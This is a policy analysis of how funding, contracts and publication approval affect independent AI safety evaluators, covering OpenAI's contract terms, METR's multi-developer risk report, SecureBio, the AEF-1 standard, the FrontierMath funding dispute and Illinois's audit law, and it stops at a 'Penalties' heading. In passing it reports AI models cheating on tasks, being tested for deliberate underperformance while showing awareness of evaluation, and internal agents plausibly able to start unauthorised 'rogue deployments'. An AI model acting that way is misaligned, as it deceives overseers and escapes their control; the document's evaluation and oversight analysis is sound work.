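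Cochrane rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. It concluded that sponsorship by manufacturers leads to more favourable findings. Companies might also choose to test their most promising products, which would make sponsored results better without any bias, but would not explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies match the studies' results less often.

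Sponsored studies were no worse on most of the usual measures of methodological quality, and they reported satisfactory blinding (keeping people unaware of who gets which treatment) more often. In *Blowback* (2006), the evaluation scholar Ernest House describes how a technically good trial can still favour its sponsor. In one example, Pfizer compared 80 mg of its own cholesterol drug with 40 mg of a competitor's. The comparison would be unfair even if both groups of patients got exactly what the protocol promised. A developer could similarly pay for a comparison of its newest safeguards with a rival's old ones.

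Newer evidence shows the same pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 279 of 303 trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product (92%), compared with 85 of 106 with mixed funding (80%). These trials were among the most cited in medicine, so they are not representative of clinical trials in general.

Sponsorship does not always inflate reported results. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, a review of animal experiments on cholesterol drugs, found larger effects in the independent studies. Yet 18 of 19 sponsored studies drew favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of 28 independent ones. This difference in conclusions could be due to chance, but it is another case in which sponsored conclusions look better than the data behind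 them.

Drug sponsors also have more control over the research than most clients of AI evaluators do. Many manufacturers run the trials themselves, so some of the evidence behind the Cochrane result is more like a developer's own safety tests than a report by METR or Apollo. The ratios show that a sponsor's money and control together are associated with favourable findings, but they do not estimate how much a fee would bias an outside evaluator who kept control of the methods and the text.

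### The case for paying, and the risks of donors

The Gujarat trial also supports paying evaluators properly. Auditors there charged too little to cover the work, so they invented data. An AI evaluator that charges nothing and has too few donors may likewise run fewer tests, or accept the developer's answers because it has no staff to check them.

The most practical argument for fees is that they help evaluators build capacity. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people at specialised nonprofits and government institutes worldwide work full-time on assessing the safety of frontier AI. A firm with steady income can hire before the next model arrives. It can also keep a team free for tests that start at short notice, which is difficult for an organisation that has to apply for a grant first.

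Fees may also raise the profession's standing. Apollo wants evaluation to resemble larger, established industries, where people expect to be paid for careful work and can build a career on it. Kalkar and colleagues argue on grounds of fairness that developers should pay for the checking, because they create the risks and earn the profits. When a charity tests a model for free, its donors subsidise a company that could probably afford to pay.

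Donors can support serious work. In its June 2026 progress report, METR credits donors' generosity for new researchers and an experienced chief operating officer. In the four months the report covers, METR completed its Frontier Risk Report and smaller assessments. METR has many donors, so it could survive losing one.

But donations are less predictable than contracts, and Koivula and Tlaie call them insufficient for an assessment industry that has to grow. A donor who gives because they fear an AI catastrophe may be less keen to fund a team that keeps finding low risk. In another invented example, a reassuring report cuts the chance of renewing a $2 million grant from 80% to 70%. By the same formula as the cost of candour, the report costs the evaluator $200,000 in expected funding. Other donors may hold shares in AI companies and prefer reassurance. Having many donors protects an evaluator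 if one of them changes their mind, but protects it less if most of them think alike.

### Pooled funds, levies and insurers

Under most proposals, developers would pay for the evaluation but not choose the evaluator. Koivula and Tlaie suggest an AI Assessment Fund, to which each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In 2025 that would have been about $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and move them to a different company after a set period.

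Giving up control of how the money is spent is a bigger obstacle to such a fund than finding the money. Anthropic plans to invest at least $1 billion over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year, which is at least four times the top of that range. Some of it will go into building capacity, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a large developer could afford the contribution several times over.

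A voluntary fund also needs its contributors to keep contributing. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on what users may post, has a similar weakness. Meta cannot take back the $130 million it put into a trust for the board, and separate trustees must agree before a board member's contract can end early. But the board cannot continue indefinitely unless Meta keeps adding money.

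Kalkar and colleagues therefore want the law to make companies pay into a fund. An administrator independent of developers and evaluators would invite bids and judge their technical quality before comparing prices. A developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it could not choose its own evaluator. The fund would pay the evaluator as it completed agreed stages, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures. It would also keep a reserve for repeating tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block.

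This plan is closer to the Gujarat package than a simple pool is, because it combines central payment with assignment and random quality checks. It would need several institutions that do not yet exist.

Some of the models for a compulsory fee are less encouraging than they look. A compulsory fee on American companies funds the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors, but the companies still hire the auditors themselves. Since 1992, drug manufacturers have paid fees towards the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products. Kalkar and colleagues treat this as a good precedent, but House criticises it. He writes that by 2005 the companies' money made up 53% of the agency's drug-review budget, which let them negotiate over how it carried out reviews. A compulsory fee gives developers less influence if they cannot bargain over what it pays for.

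Brundage and colleagues see particular promise in payment by insurers or regulators. An insurer that covers a developer's losses wants to know how likely they are, so it has a reason to prefer an accurate evaluator to a friendly one. But it cares mainly about the losses it would have to pay. If a policy covered at most $500 million, the insurer would pay the same for an accident that cost $1 billion as for one that cost $100 billion. Koivula and Tlaie add that AI risks may be too global for ordinary insurance, and that clear liability laws would have to come first.

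| Proposal | Who chooses the evaluator | Who sets the fee | Who can end the relationship | Incentive that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pooled fund | The fund | The fund | The fund, though a developer can stop contributing | To avoid upsetting the largest contributors |
| Compulsory levy | A committee under the fund administrator | Evaluators bid and the administrator decides | The administrator | To please the administrator, while developers lobby over the rules |
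| Insurer pays | The insurer | The insurer and the evaluator | The insurer | To be accurate about insured losses, without losing the developer as a customer |
| Regulator pays | The regulator | The regulator | The regulator | To avoid embarrassing the regulator or the government |
| Regulator orders a review and the developer pays | The regulator or the developer | Whoever appoints the evaluator | Whoever appoints the evaluator | To be chosen again by whoever made the appointment |
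| Business customers pay | The customers | The customers and the evaluator | The customers | To concentrate on the customers' own uses and neglect wider dangers |

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require a financial firm to undergo a review by an outside "skilled person". Either the regulator or the firm may appoint the reviewer. The firm pays in both cases, but a reviewer whom the firm appoints has to worry about whether the firm will appoint them again.

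Brundage and colleagues do not yet recommend any of these models, because there is so little evidence on how well the alternatives work. Whichever model a government or industry adopted, the rules would also have to require developers to give the evaluator access.

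## Who controls what is published about an AI evaluation

An evaluator with steady funding and deep access may still be unable to tell the public what it found. Almost everything it sees at a developer is confidential, and the contract may make the evaluator's results confidential too. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 do not limit the reasons it can refuse to approve a report, although the company says it checks only for confidentiality and accuracy. METR has since published a report on four developers without needing their approval. But those developers decided which of their secrets could appear in it, and any of them could have withdrawn without readers finding out.

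### OpenAI's contract terms

OpenAI published three excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. It called them illustrative, so other agreements may differ, and the terms in newer agreements may have changed since OpenAI issued new principles for assessors in September 2026.

The publication clause lets the evaluator use its work for non-commercial research and academic publication, as long as it doesn't disclose OpenAI's confidential information without prior written permission. OpenAI must also review the text and approve it in writing before any publication. Under some of the contracts, OpenAI apparently owns the work, because the clause provides for OpenAI to license it back to the evaluator.

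"Confidential information" here includes OpenAI's unreleased models, their outputs, and any work the evaluator created by using them. If an evaluator sends 500 dangerous requests to an unreleased model and it complies with 120, both the 120 answers and the evaluator's finding that the model complied 24% of the time are confidential.

A model stops being "non-public" once OpenAI releases it, but the definition applies to each version and snapshot separately. Evaluators often test an early snapshot that differs slightly from the product. Read literally, the clause keeps results from that snapshot confidential even after launch. The same goes for a helpful-only version, which OpenAI doesn't release but which is often the best for measuring dangerous abilities.

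A separate confidentiality clause covers whatever the evaluator learns about OpenAI's business and technology, the evaluator's work product, and the terms of the contract. The evaluator may use this information only to do the job. The clause exempts information that is already public, that the evaluator already had, or that it properly got from someone else. An evaluator whose report OpenAI had rejected therefore couldn't publish the results or the clause that allowed the rejection, and even announcing the rejection might breach the contract.

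The third excerpt is less restrictive and seems to come from a different kind of agreement. Information stops being confidential after two years unless it is a trade secret, but two years is a long time in this field. Something OpenAI disclosed about GPT-5 in July 2025 would stay confidential until July 2027, even though METR was already testing GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The agreement also permits disclosures that a law or court requires, as long as the evaluator tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

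Under the same agreement, a researcher can publish non-commercial work without approval if the results come from a publicly available version. An evaluator whose results were blocked could therefore repeat the test, but only after the launch. People who independently test public models also risk losing their access or facing legal threats, according to earlier research reviewed in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026).

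### Reasons for refusing approval

OpenAI says it reviews and approves publications "to ensure both confidentiality and factual accuracy". Both are legitimate reasons for a client to comment on a draft, but the approval clause, as published, mentions neither. It also sets no deadline, does not require OpenAI to explain a refusal, and gives the evaluator nobody to appeal to.

Suppose a draft states that a model "readily" helps with hacking and that it completed 30 of 50 attacks. If the model actually completed 20, OpenAI should correct the figure. If OpenAI objects to the word "readily", it is disputing an interpretation, which is the evaluator's to make. Under this clause, OpenAI can withhold approval to publish until both the figure and the word are removed. It can also approve an unwelcome report three months after the model's launch, when few people will still be looking for it.

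OpenAI names three reports that came out after its review: METR's on GPT-5, Apollo's on o1 and Irregular's on GPT-5. These show that OpenAI does let evaluators publish. To judge how strictly it uses its power over publication, readers would also need to know how many reports evaluators submitted and what OpenAI asked them to change. Under terms like these, an outsider could not tell whether OpenAI has ever blocked a report for being unfavourable.

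A narrower clause could give OpenAI 20 working days to remove listed kinds of secrets and point out errors, after which the evaluator would be free to publish. This could protect everything OpenAI says it wants to protect. The 20 days should start when the evaluator sends the draft, because British departments can postpone their own publication deadline by not accepting a draft.

The terms of Transluce's pilot are closer to this, since Transluce keeps most editorial control and a board committee hears disputes. The contract should also leave evaluators in charge of their own working papers. GovAI warns that giving the developer too much control over an evaluator's notes or records could undermine the assessment's independence, or at least its credibility.

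### METR's agreements with four developers

METR tried a different arrangement for its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. It tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and received a wide range of non-public information from the companies. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided what non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

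None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report. METR described this as a meaningful improvement over earlier arrangements, which had required it to submit certain evaluation reports for approval. It sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date to notify them, and made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

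The companies could still influence the report, because each could redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR flagged a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgement. Several interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without any note. Such editing can make a conclusion harder to check even if the conclusion itself doesn't change. For example, if a report states that monitoring missed misbehaviour "at one company", readers don't know which company to ask about its response.

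Each company could also leave the exercise for any reason until it approved the first release of its non-public information. If one had left, METR would have published a report on the remaining companies, and readers would not have known that another had taken part.

Silent withdrawals can make an industry look safer than it is. Suppose an evaluator examines ten developers and finds a serious problem at four. If two of those four withdraw, the report covers eight developers, two of which have a serious problem. Readers see a rate of 25% when the true rate is 40%, even though every published finding is accurate and unedited.

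METR's general confidentiality rules make such a withdrawal even harder to detect. In a February 2026 description of these rules, METR wrote that staff could easily make the mistake of confirming that it does *not* have access to something. The rule against such denials makes sense, because a few of them could reveal by elimination which company's model METR was testing. But it also means that a journalist who asked whether a particular company had dropped out should get no answer.

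Letting companies withdraw quietly may have been a reasonable concession for a first attempt. METR had no established template to offer them, and fewer might have joined without that option. For a later round, which METR tentatively planned for late 2026, it could publish the list of participants at the start so that any withdrawal would be publicly visible.

METR also said that its need for good working relationships affected smaller decisions. It contested redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons to, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment.

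Leaving out a weak claim is normally good practice, but it matters whether METR was equally strict with claims that favoured the companies. If an evaluator drops weak criticism but keeps weak praise, its report will be too favourable, even if each remaining criticism is sound. METR stands by its conclusions, which were uncomfortable for the companies. It found that their internal AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments" (agents running without human knowledge or permission), but not to make them highly robust.

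The avoidance of comparisons may continue after the pilot. Under METR's policy, staff who comment on a developer must rely only on public information. They may compare two models' scores on a test, but outside official communications they should not make sweeping statements, such as saying that one company has nothing close to a certain capability. This prevents leaks, but it also means that some of the people best placed to rank the developers' safety work will not do so in public.

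### SecureBio's limits on redaction

SecureBio sends its report to the developer before publication, and the developer can point out confidential business information for SecureBio to redact. But SecureBio does not let developers redact results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. If SecureBio redacts something, it states whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions.

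It also withholds biological information that could help someone cause harm. It decides what is too dangerous to publish by using an existing list of material that AI models should refuse to provide, or by consulting academics, civil society and governments. A developer therefore cannot get a result removed merely by calling it dangerous.

Business secrets are more difficult, because a developer may argue that a safeguard's failure itself reveals how the safeguard works. SecureBio's published rules do not name anyone to settle such a dispute.

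When SecureBio considers publication appropriate, it issues its own report or statement alongside the developer's so that nobody takes its findings out of context. It did this for GPT-5.5. A system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model) may give an outside evaluator only a few lines, which the developer chooses. If a 20-page assessment found one serious weakness and nine minor ones, the developer could report only that most were minor.

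These rules bind SecureBio, but they bind a developer only if the contract includes them. An evaluator that promised full control of its text and then signed a clause like the one OpenAI published could not keep both commitments. Readers can rely on the rules only if they know the developer has agreed to them. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026 addresses this by calling on companies to help evaluators be open about their access and the broader terms of the work.

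### The AEF-1 standard

SecureBio's rules build on AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations that the Forum published in December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* page describes AEF-1 as a standard and checklist. SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and groups its requirements under five headings.

| Requirement | How SecureBio meets it | What a developer could still do |
|---|---|---|
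| Sufficient access and resources | It asks for a version close to the final product and one without safeguards, and reports which it received. | Refuse, and leave the evaluator to report the gap |
| Few conflicts of interest | It accepts no contingent payment and no control by developers, and discloses its funding and other conflicts. | Offer a job, or stop inviting the evaluator |
| Analytic autonomy | It chooses the methods and controls the analysis, interpretation and write-up. | Limit the evidence available for analysis |
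| Transparent methods and results | It reports the tests, settings, results, model versions and time allowed. | Argue that some of these details are sensitive |
| Protection of sensitive information | It withholds dangerous details and protected intellectual property, and states whether this affects its conclusions. | Claim that an embarrassing detail is protected |

The autonomy requirement conflicts most with OpenAI's 2025 approval clause, because an evaluator can't fully control its write-up if another party can block publication. The conflict-of-interest rules have drawn the most detailed criticism, from Joe Bak-Coleman, who writes about research on technology and society. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes the standard's wording and argues that the wording leaves large gaps.

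One item on the AEF-1 checklist is whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. It does not cover someone who left the developer last month, recently finished a consulting job there, or has an offer to start next month. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats interests as relevant for 48 months. Bak-Coleman points out that one person credited in METR's Frontier Risk Report had recently left OpenAI, and that the report's checklist did not mention this.

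In METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, an evaluator had been in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still "No". METR disclosed the talks in the assessment's disclosures section, which is Bak-Coleman's source for them, but a reader who looked only at the checklist would have got the wrong impression. Asking about the past four years and any current job talks would solve most of this problem.

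AEF-1 rules out organisational or financial control of an assessor by the developer under evaluation, but Bak-Coleman notes that it does not expressly rule out control by a rival. In April 2025 Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which became an embedded assessor at OpenAI in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could go ahead with the assessment. There is no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Two American heart associations have a stricter rule for their guideline panels, where members with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

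Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies and can't stop the hope of future access from influencing an evaluation. No disclosure form could fix the second problem, because every evaluator would truthfully report that it wants to be invited back.

AEF-1 covers access, methods and redactions as well as conflicts of interest, so Bak-Coleman goes too far in contrasting its 19 pages with the single page medical journal editors use for conflicts alone. A fairer complaint is that the people who wrote the rules are also bound by them. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, and Bak-Coleman's earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), describes extensive ties between the Forum's twelve member organisations, the AI industry and a small circle of charitable funders. These ties are a reason to have outsiders revise the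 standard, though they do not make it wrong.

### What a report has to disclose

An evaluator with complete editorial control can still publish a report that nobody can check. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that every report state which claim the test was meant to support and give evidence that the result is valid. The claim might be about the most a model can do, how well its safeguards resist attack, or how it compares with other models, and the same score can be good evidence for one of these claims and poor evidence for another.

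The playbook lists six things to disclose.

- The claim that the evaluation tests
- The content of the tasks
- The system tested, including its tools and safeguards
- The budget of time, attempts and computing
- The methods used to draw out the model's best performance
- The checks for cheating, refusals, leaked answers and deliberate underperformance

OpenAI's examples show how misleading a score can be without these details. METR initially estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after human reviewers found that the model had cheated on some tasks. In hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. A developer that wanted its model to look safe could report an accurate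 score from only the lower-budget test.

In the third example, Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose if told that high scores might lead its developers to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model passed, still answering correctly. But in 52% of the samples with this warning, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the control samples. Without that figure, readers would have no reason to doubt that the model would behave the same way outside a test.

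The STREAM standard covers the reports that developers publish about their own models. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and drew up a checklist for tests of chemical and biological abilities. Many items are technical, such as the number of questions, the exact model version and the uncertainty of the scores. Others would make it harder for a client to influence the interpretation, such as stating what result would rule a dangerous ability in or out, what evidence would prove the conclusions wrong, and whether the developer registered these conditions in advance.

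Suppose a developer announces before a test that a score below 40% would rule out a dangerous ability, and the model scores 45%. The developer can still argue that 40% was too strict, but it has to argue this openly. McCaslin and colleagues also want reports to include any notable disagreements about the results, and how long staff had to interpret them before release. If an evaluator thought the danger was high and the developer thought it was low, readers would learn both opinions instead of a compromise.

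The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, has published similar advice for outside evaluators. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises them to keep full logs and to record the exact model version, all relevant settings, and any settings they tried and rejected. Anyone who doubts a result can then check whether the evaluator ran the test once or picked the best of several attempts.

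The network also recommends using separate questions to tune the test and to produce the final score, and suggests a starting split of 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. It describes preregistration as best practice. Under its unusually broad definition, evaluators write, review and approve the planned experiments, and even a draft report of results, before they set up the model. A developer that has agreed where each result will appear before anyone knows the results would struggle to justify asking for bad ones to be moved to an appendix.

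The network's document covers only tests that software can score automatically. It leaves out safeguard testing, models' tendencies to misbehave and the interpretation of results, which are the areas where a developer and an evaluator could disagree most. Its advice would be more useful for checking a mathematics score than for checking a judgement that the risk of sabotage is low.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a method for those broader judgements. Evaluators would try to verify or disprove the developer's safety claims and report the results publicly. If the developer had to publish its claims before the assessment began, readers could see whether the evaluator had left any unchecked and ask why.

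In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends that evaluators explain why they developed a test, which risks it addresses and where its results apply. But it also accepts "selective disclosure", which the AI Security Institute describes as withholding details such as weapons-related test questions and ways of getting round safeguards. Publishing these could help attackers, and future models might learn the test answers in training.

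McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers show such details to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and include a statement from that party in the report. This is much better than an unexplained gap, as long as the developer can't choose a sympathetic third party. OpenAI's playbook has no equivalent. It makes all its recommended disclosures "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns" and does not specify who decides whether a concern is justified.

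Neither the playbook's list nor the STREAM checklist includes who paid for the evaluation, what changes the developer requested to the draft, or what it redacted. An evaluator could therefore meet every technical requirement on both without disclosing the developer's influence. AEF-1 covers funding and redactions, so an evaluator would need to follow it as well as one of the technical standards. The evaluator could also add a log of the developer's comments to the report.

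### FrontierMath

A dispute over a mathematics test shows why reports on evaluations should disclose their funding. In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, announced FrontierMath, a test made up of very hard, mostly unpublished problems by professional mathematicians. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model and a score of about 25% on the test. Epoch had not mentioned OpenAI's support for FrontierMath in the first four versions of its paper, and disclosed it in the fifth, published the same day as OpenAI's announcement.

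According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems for the benchmark. It could see the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions with anyone else, so OpenAI's competitors did not have the same access.

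The contract also required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before disclosing OpenAI's involvement. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement but received it only shortly before OpenAI announced o3. In the weeks between the two announcements, readers of the paper could not have known that OpenAI, whose models would be tested on the problems, had paid for them. After the December announcement, Epoch still did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them.

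That came out after a complaint on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Its author wrote that many of the mathematicians who supplied the problems had not known about OpenAI's role, and had signed agreements to keep the problems secret. In a reply, an Epoch staff member admitted that this was a mistake and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. He said OpenAI had promised, but only verbally, not to train models on the problems.

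Epoch's accounts are not entirely consistent. In the LessWrong reply, Epoch said the contract had "specifically prevented" it from disclosing the source of the funding and OpenAI's access to the data. It later said the agreement had not stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both can be true if Epoch was free to mention a sponsor but not to name it. Epoch had told some mathematicians that an AI lab was providing funding, without naming the lab.

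The accounts of the withheld problems are harder to reconcile. The LessWrong reply described them as an existing safeguard that let Epoch check models independently. At about the same time, Epoch's lead mathematician wrote that Epoch was still developing the set and had not yet verified OpenAI's score. He personally believed the score was legitimate, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until its own test was complete.

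Even a finished set of 50 problems would have been a weak check. If a model's true success rate is 25%, the margin of error on the difference between its score on 50 withheld problems and its score on the other 250 is:

1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 50 + 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 250) ≈ 0.13

Access to the answers could have raised OpenAI's score by ten points without showing clearly in the comparison. OpenAI would also have had the wording of the 50 problems and could have worked on them itself.

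There is no evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. But a company can benefit from seeing a test without training on it, for example by choosing the experimental model that scores best on it. Several people on LessWrong raised this possibility, which a promise not to train on the problems would not rule out.

Epoch promised that in future it would disclose industry funding and access to data from the outset. By April 2026, Our World in Data (2026) stated beside its chart of FrontierMath scores that OpenAI had funded the test and that OpenAI's models were among those tested.

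### Publication terms compared

The table sets these arrangements beside Transluce's pilot at OpenAI. OpenAI's row describes only the published excerpts, and SecureBio's describes its own policy.

| Arrangement | Who reviews, and on what grounds | Who decides disputes | Are funding and redactions declared? | Can an unfavourable report vanish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract excerpts, 2025 | OpenAI, for confidentiality and accuracy by its own account, but the approval clause names no grounds | OpenAI, by giving or withholding approval | The contract terms are confidential, and the excerpts do not require a note about redactions. | Yes, if OpenAI withholds approval, though one agreement frees results from public models |
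| METR's Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | Each developer, for any non-public information about itself | The developer for its own information, and METR for the rest | METR publishes its funding policy, and noted redactions only if it thought them highly relevant. | The public report could not, but one developer's part in it could |
| SecureBio's policy, 2026 | The developer, for confidential business information | Nobody named | Yes, including whether redactions affect the conclusions | Possibly, if the contract gives the developer a veto or SecureBio considers publication inappropriate |
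| FrontierMath, 2024 | OpenAI, before Epoch could name it as funder or share the problems | OpenAI, by giving or withholding permission | Epoch declared the funding late, and OpenAI's access to the data later still. | No, because Epoch could publish any model's score |
| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI, 2026 | OpenAI, for intellectual property and other non-public information | Company executives first, then a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | Transluce published the main terms in advance and will list the access OpenAI refused. | Results about internal-only models can, but Transluce otherwise keeps editorial control |

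## What laws and public commitments require of hired AI auditors

Transluce's publication terms bind OpenAI only because OpenAI agreed to them, whereas a law could bind every developer. By December 2026, Illinois had passed a law requiring annual audits of large frontier AI developers, the European Union had included outside evaluation in a voluntary code, and six companies had promised the White House they would hire outside auditors by the end of the year. All three let the developer choose its auditor and switch to a different one next time. The Illinois law has the strongest publication requirement, but the developer writes most of the rules that its auditor checks it against.

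### The rules side by side

Illinois Senate Bill 315 is the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits begin in 2028.

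The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026, is a short joint declaration by President Trump and six companies.

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, an older European law, requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire and pay an auditor every year. The audits cover content moderation, advertising and similar duties, but the article regulates the same relationship between a company and the auditor it pays.

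| | Illinois law | EU Code of Practice | White House accord | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor? | The developer | The developer | The company | The platform |
| Who pays? | The developer may pay, but no payment may depend on the results. | The Code does not settle this. | The accord does not settle this. | The platform pays, and the fee may not depend on the result. |
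| What makes the auditor independent? | Neither side has a financial interest in the other. | The Code asks for independence, but its detailed criteria cover expertise, security and confidentiality. | The accord does not define independence. | The auditor has no conflict of interest, has sold no related services in the past year, and has served no more than ten years in a row. |
| What must it see? | All materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | Adequate access and information | Not specified | All relevant data and premises, and answers to its questions |
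| What is published? | A summary and a redacted report, within 30 days | Summaries, where needed to deal with serious risks | Nothing | A redacted report, within three months |
| What happens on breach? | A penalty of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | A fine under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No penalty | A fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |

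California and New York require frontier AI developers to make disclosures, but neither state's frontier AI law requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how far outside evaluators were involved with each new model. A developer could comply by reporting that no outside evaluators were involved. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual audits, but the governor vetoed it.

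### What an Illinois auditor will check

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted form of SB 315, requires audits of "large frontier developers", defined as companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. It must also hire a third party every year to audit its compliance.

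Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Act as a shift from requiring companies to document their risk management to requiring them to show that it works. This is true of the developer's procedures but less so of its safety standards, because the developer sets its own danger thresholds and the Act requires only that its framework describe how it sets them.

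Suppose a framework promises extra safeguards once a model can guide a novice through every step of making a known virus. The auditor can check whether the developer ran the test, read the result correctly and added any safeguards the result required. If the model can guide the novice through only nine of the ten steps, the developer has kept its promise even without adding the safeguards, and the auditor can properly report compliance. The Act does not ask the auditor to assess whether the threshold should have been lower.

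The developer may also change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. Readers will therefore be able to see when a threshold changes, which they could not do if the threshold appeared only in a private contract. The framework and audit duties both start on January 1, 2028, so the first auditors may have little conduct to examine.

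The audit covers only the section of the Act on the framework and related reports. The duties to report serious incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor would check whether the framework describes how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, and whether staff follow the framework, but would not have to check whether the developer had reported every incident to the state.

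### Independence and access in Illinois

Under the ban on financial interests, neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a stake in the other. If Anthropic still has its investment in Goodfire, it could not hire Goodfire for this audit. OpenAI could, because the ban does not mention stakes held by a developer's rivals.

The Act does not define "financial interest". The term cannot include the audit fee, which the Act allows, but it is unclear whether it includes a large consulting contract. A firm could help a developer design its safety controls and later audit them, and the two could argue that neither had a financial interest in the other. The Act requires only that the report disclose individual auditors' conflicts. An auditor who had talked to the developer about a job would have to be named, but the Act would not clearly exclude them from the audit.

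Auditors must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier AI safety. They must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Unlike accountants, frontier AI auditors have no long-established standards of this kind, and the Act names nobody to decide which standards count or which firms are competent.

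The Act gives auditors a broad right of access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. But the word "materials" does not clearly cover a working model or a conversation with an engineer. An auditor could argue that good auditing practice requires tests and interviews, and the developer could reply that the documents are enough. The Act does not say who would settle the dispute.

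To protect its secrets, the developer may also make the auditor read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions make sense for model weights or instructions for a weapon, but applying them to everything could leave the auditor unable to prove later what it had read. If the two sides disagreed about whether a safety test took place in March or in May, the auditor would have only its memory of a document that the developer still held.

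### What the public and the state will see

The Illinois report must contain much of what a reader would need to judge the audit. It must describe any material departures from the requirements, assess the developer's internal controls, explain the audit's methods and the information reviewed, and list the people involved and their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it. The developer therefore cannot lawfully withhold a completed report from the public, as OpenAI's 2025 contract terms would have allowed.

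The developer makes the redactions and may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Where those concerns permit, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. This requirement is stricter than METR's 2026 arrangement with four developers, under which METR marked only the redactions it considered highly relevant.

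State officials may see no more of an audit report than the public does. The developer sends a redacted copy to the Illinois emergency management agency and the attorney general, and the same redactions apply if they request the report. The Act exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters evidently thought officials might obtain one, perhaps during a lawsuit. But officials who have only the redacted report will have trouble knowing when a lawsuit is worth bringing. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, regulators get the complete report and the platform's reasons for each redaction.

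The 30-day period also has the same weakness as the British civil service's 12-week publication rule, because it begins only when the developer receives the report. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so a developer could delay publication for months by disputing the wording of the draft. The Act also does not require a list of the changes the developer requested or the documents it refused to provide.

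### Penalties

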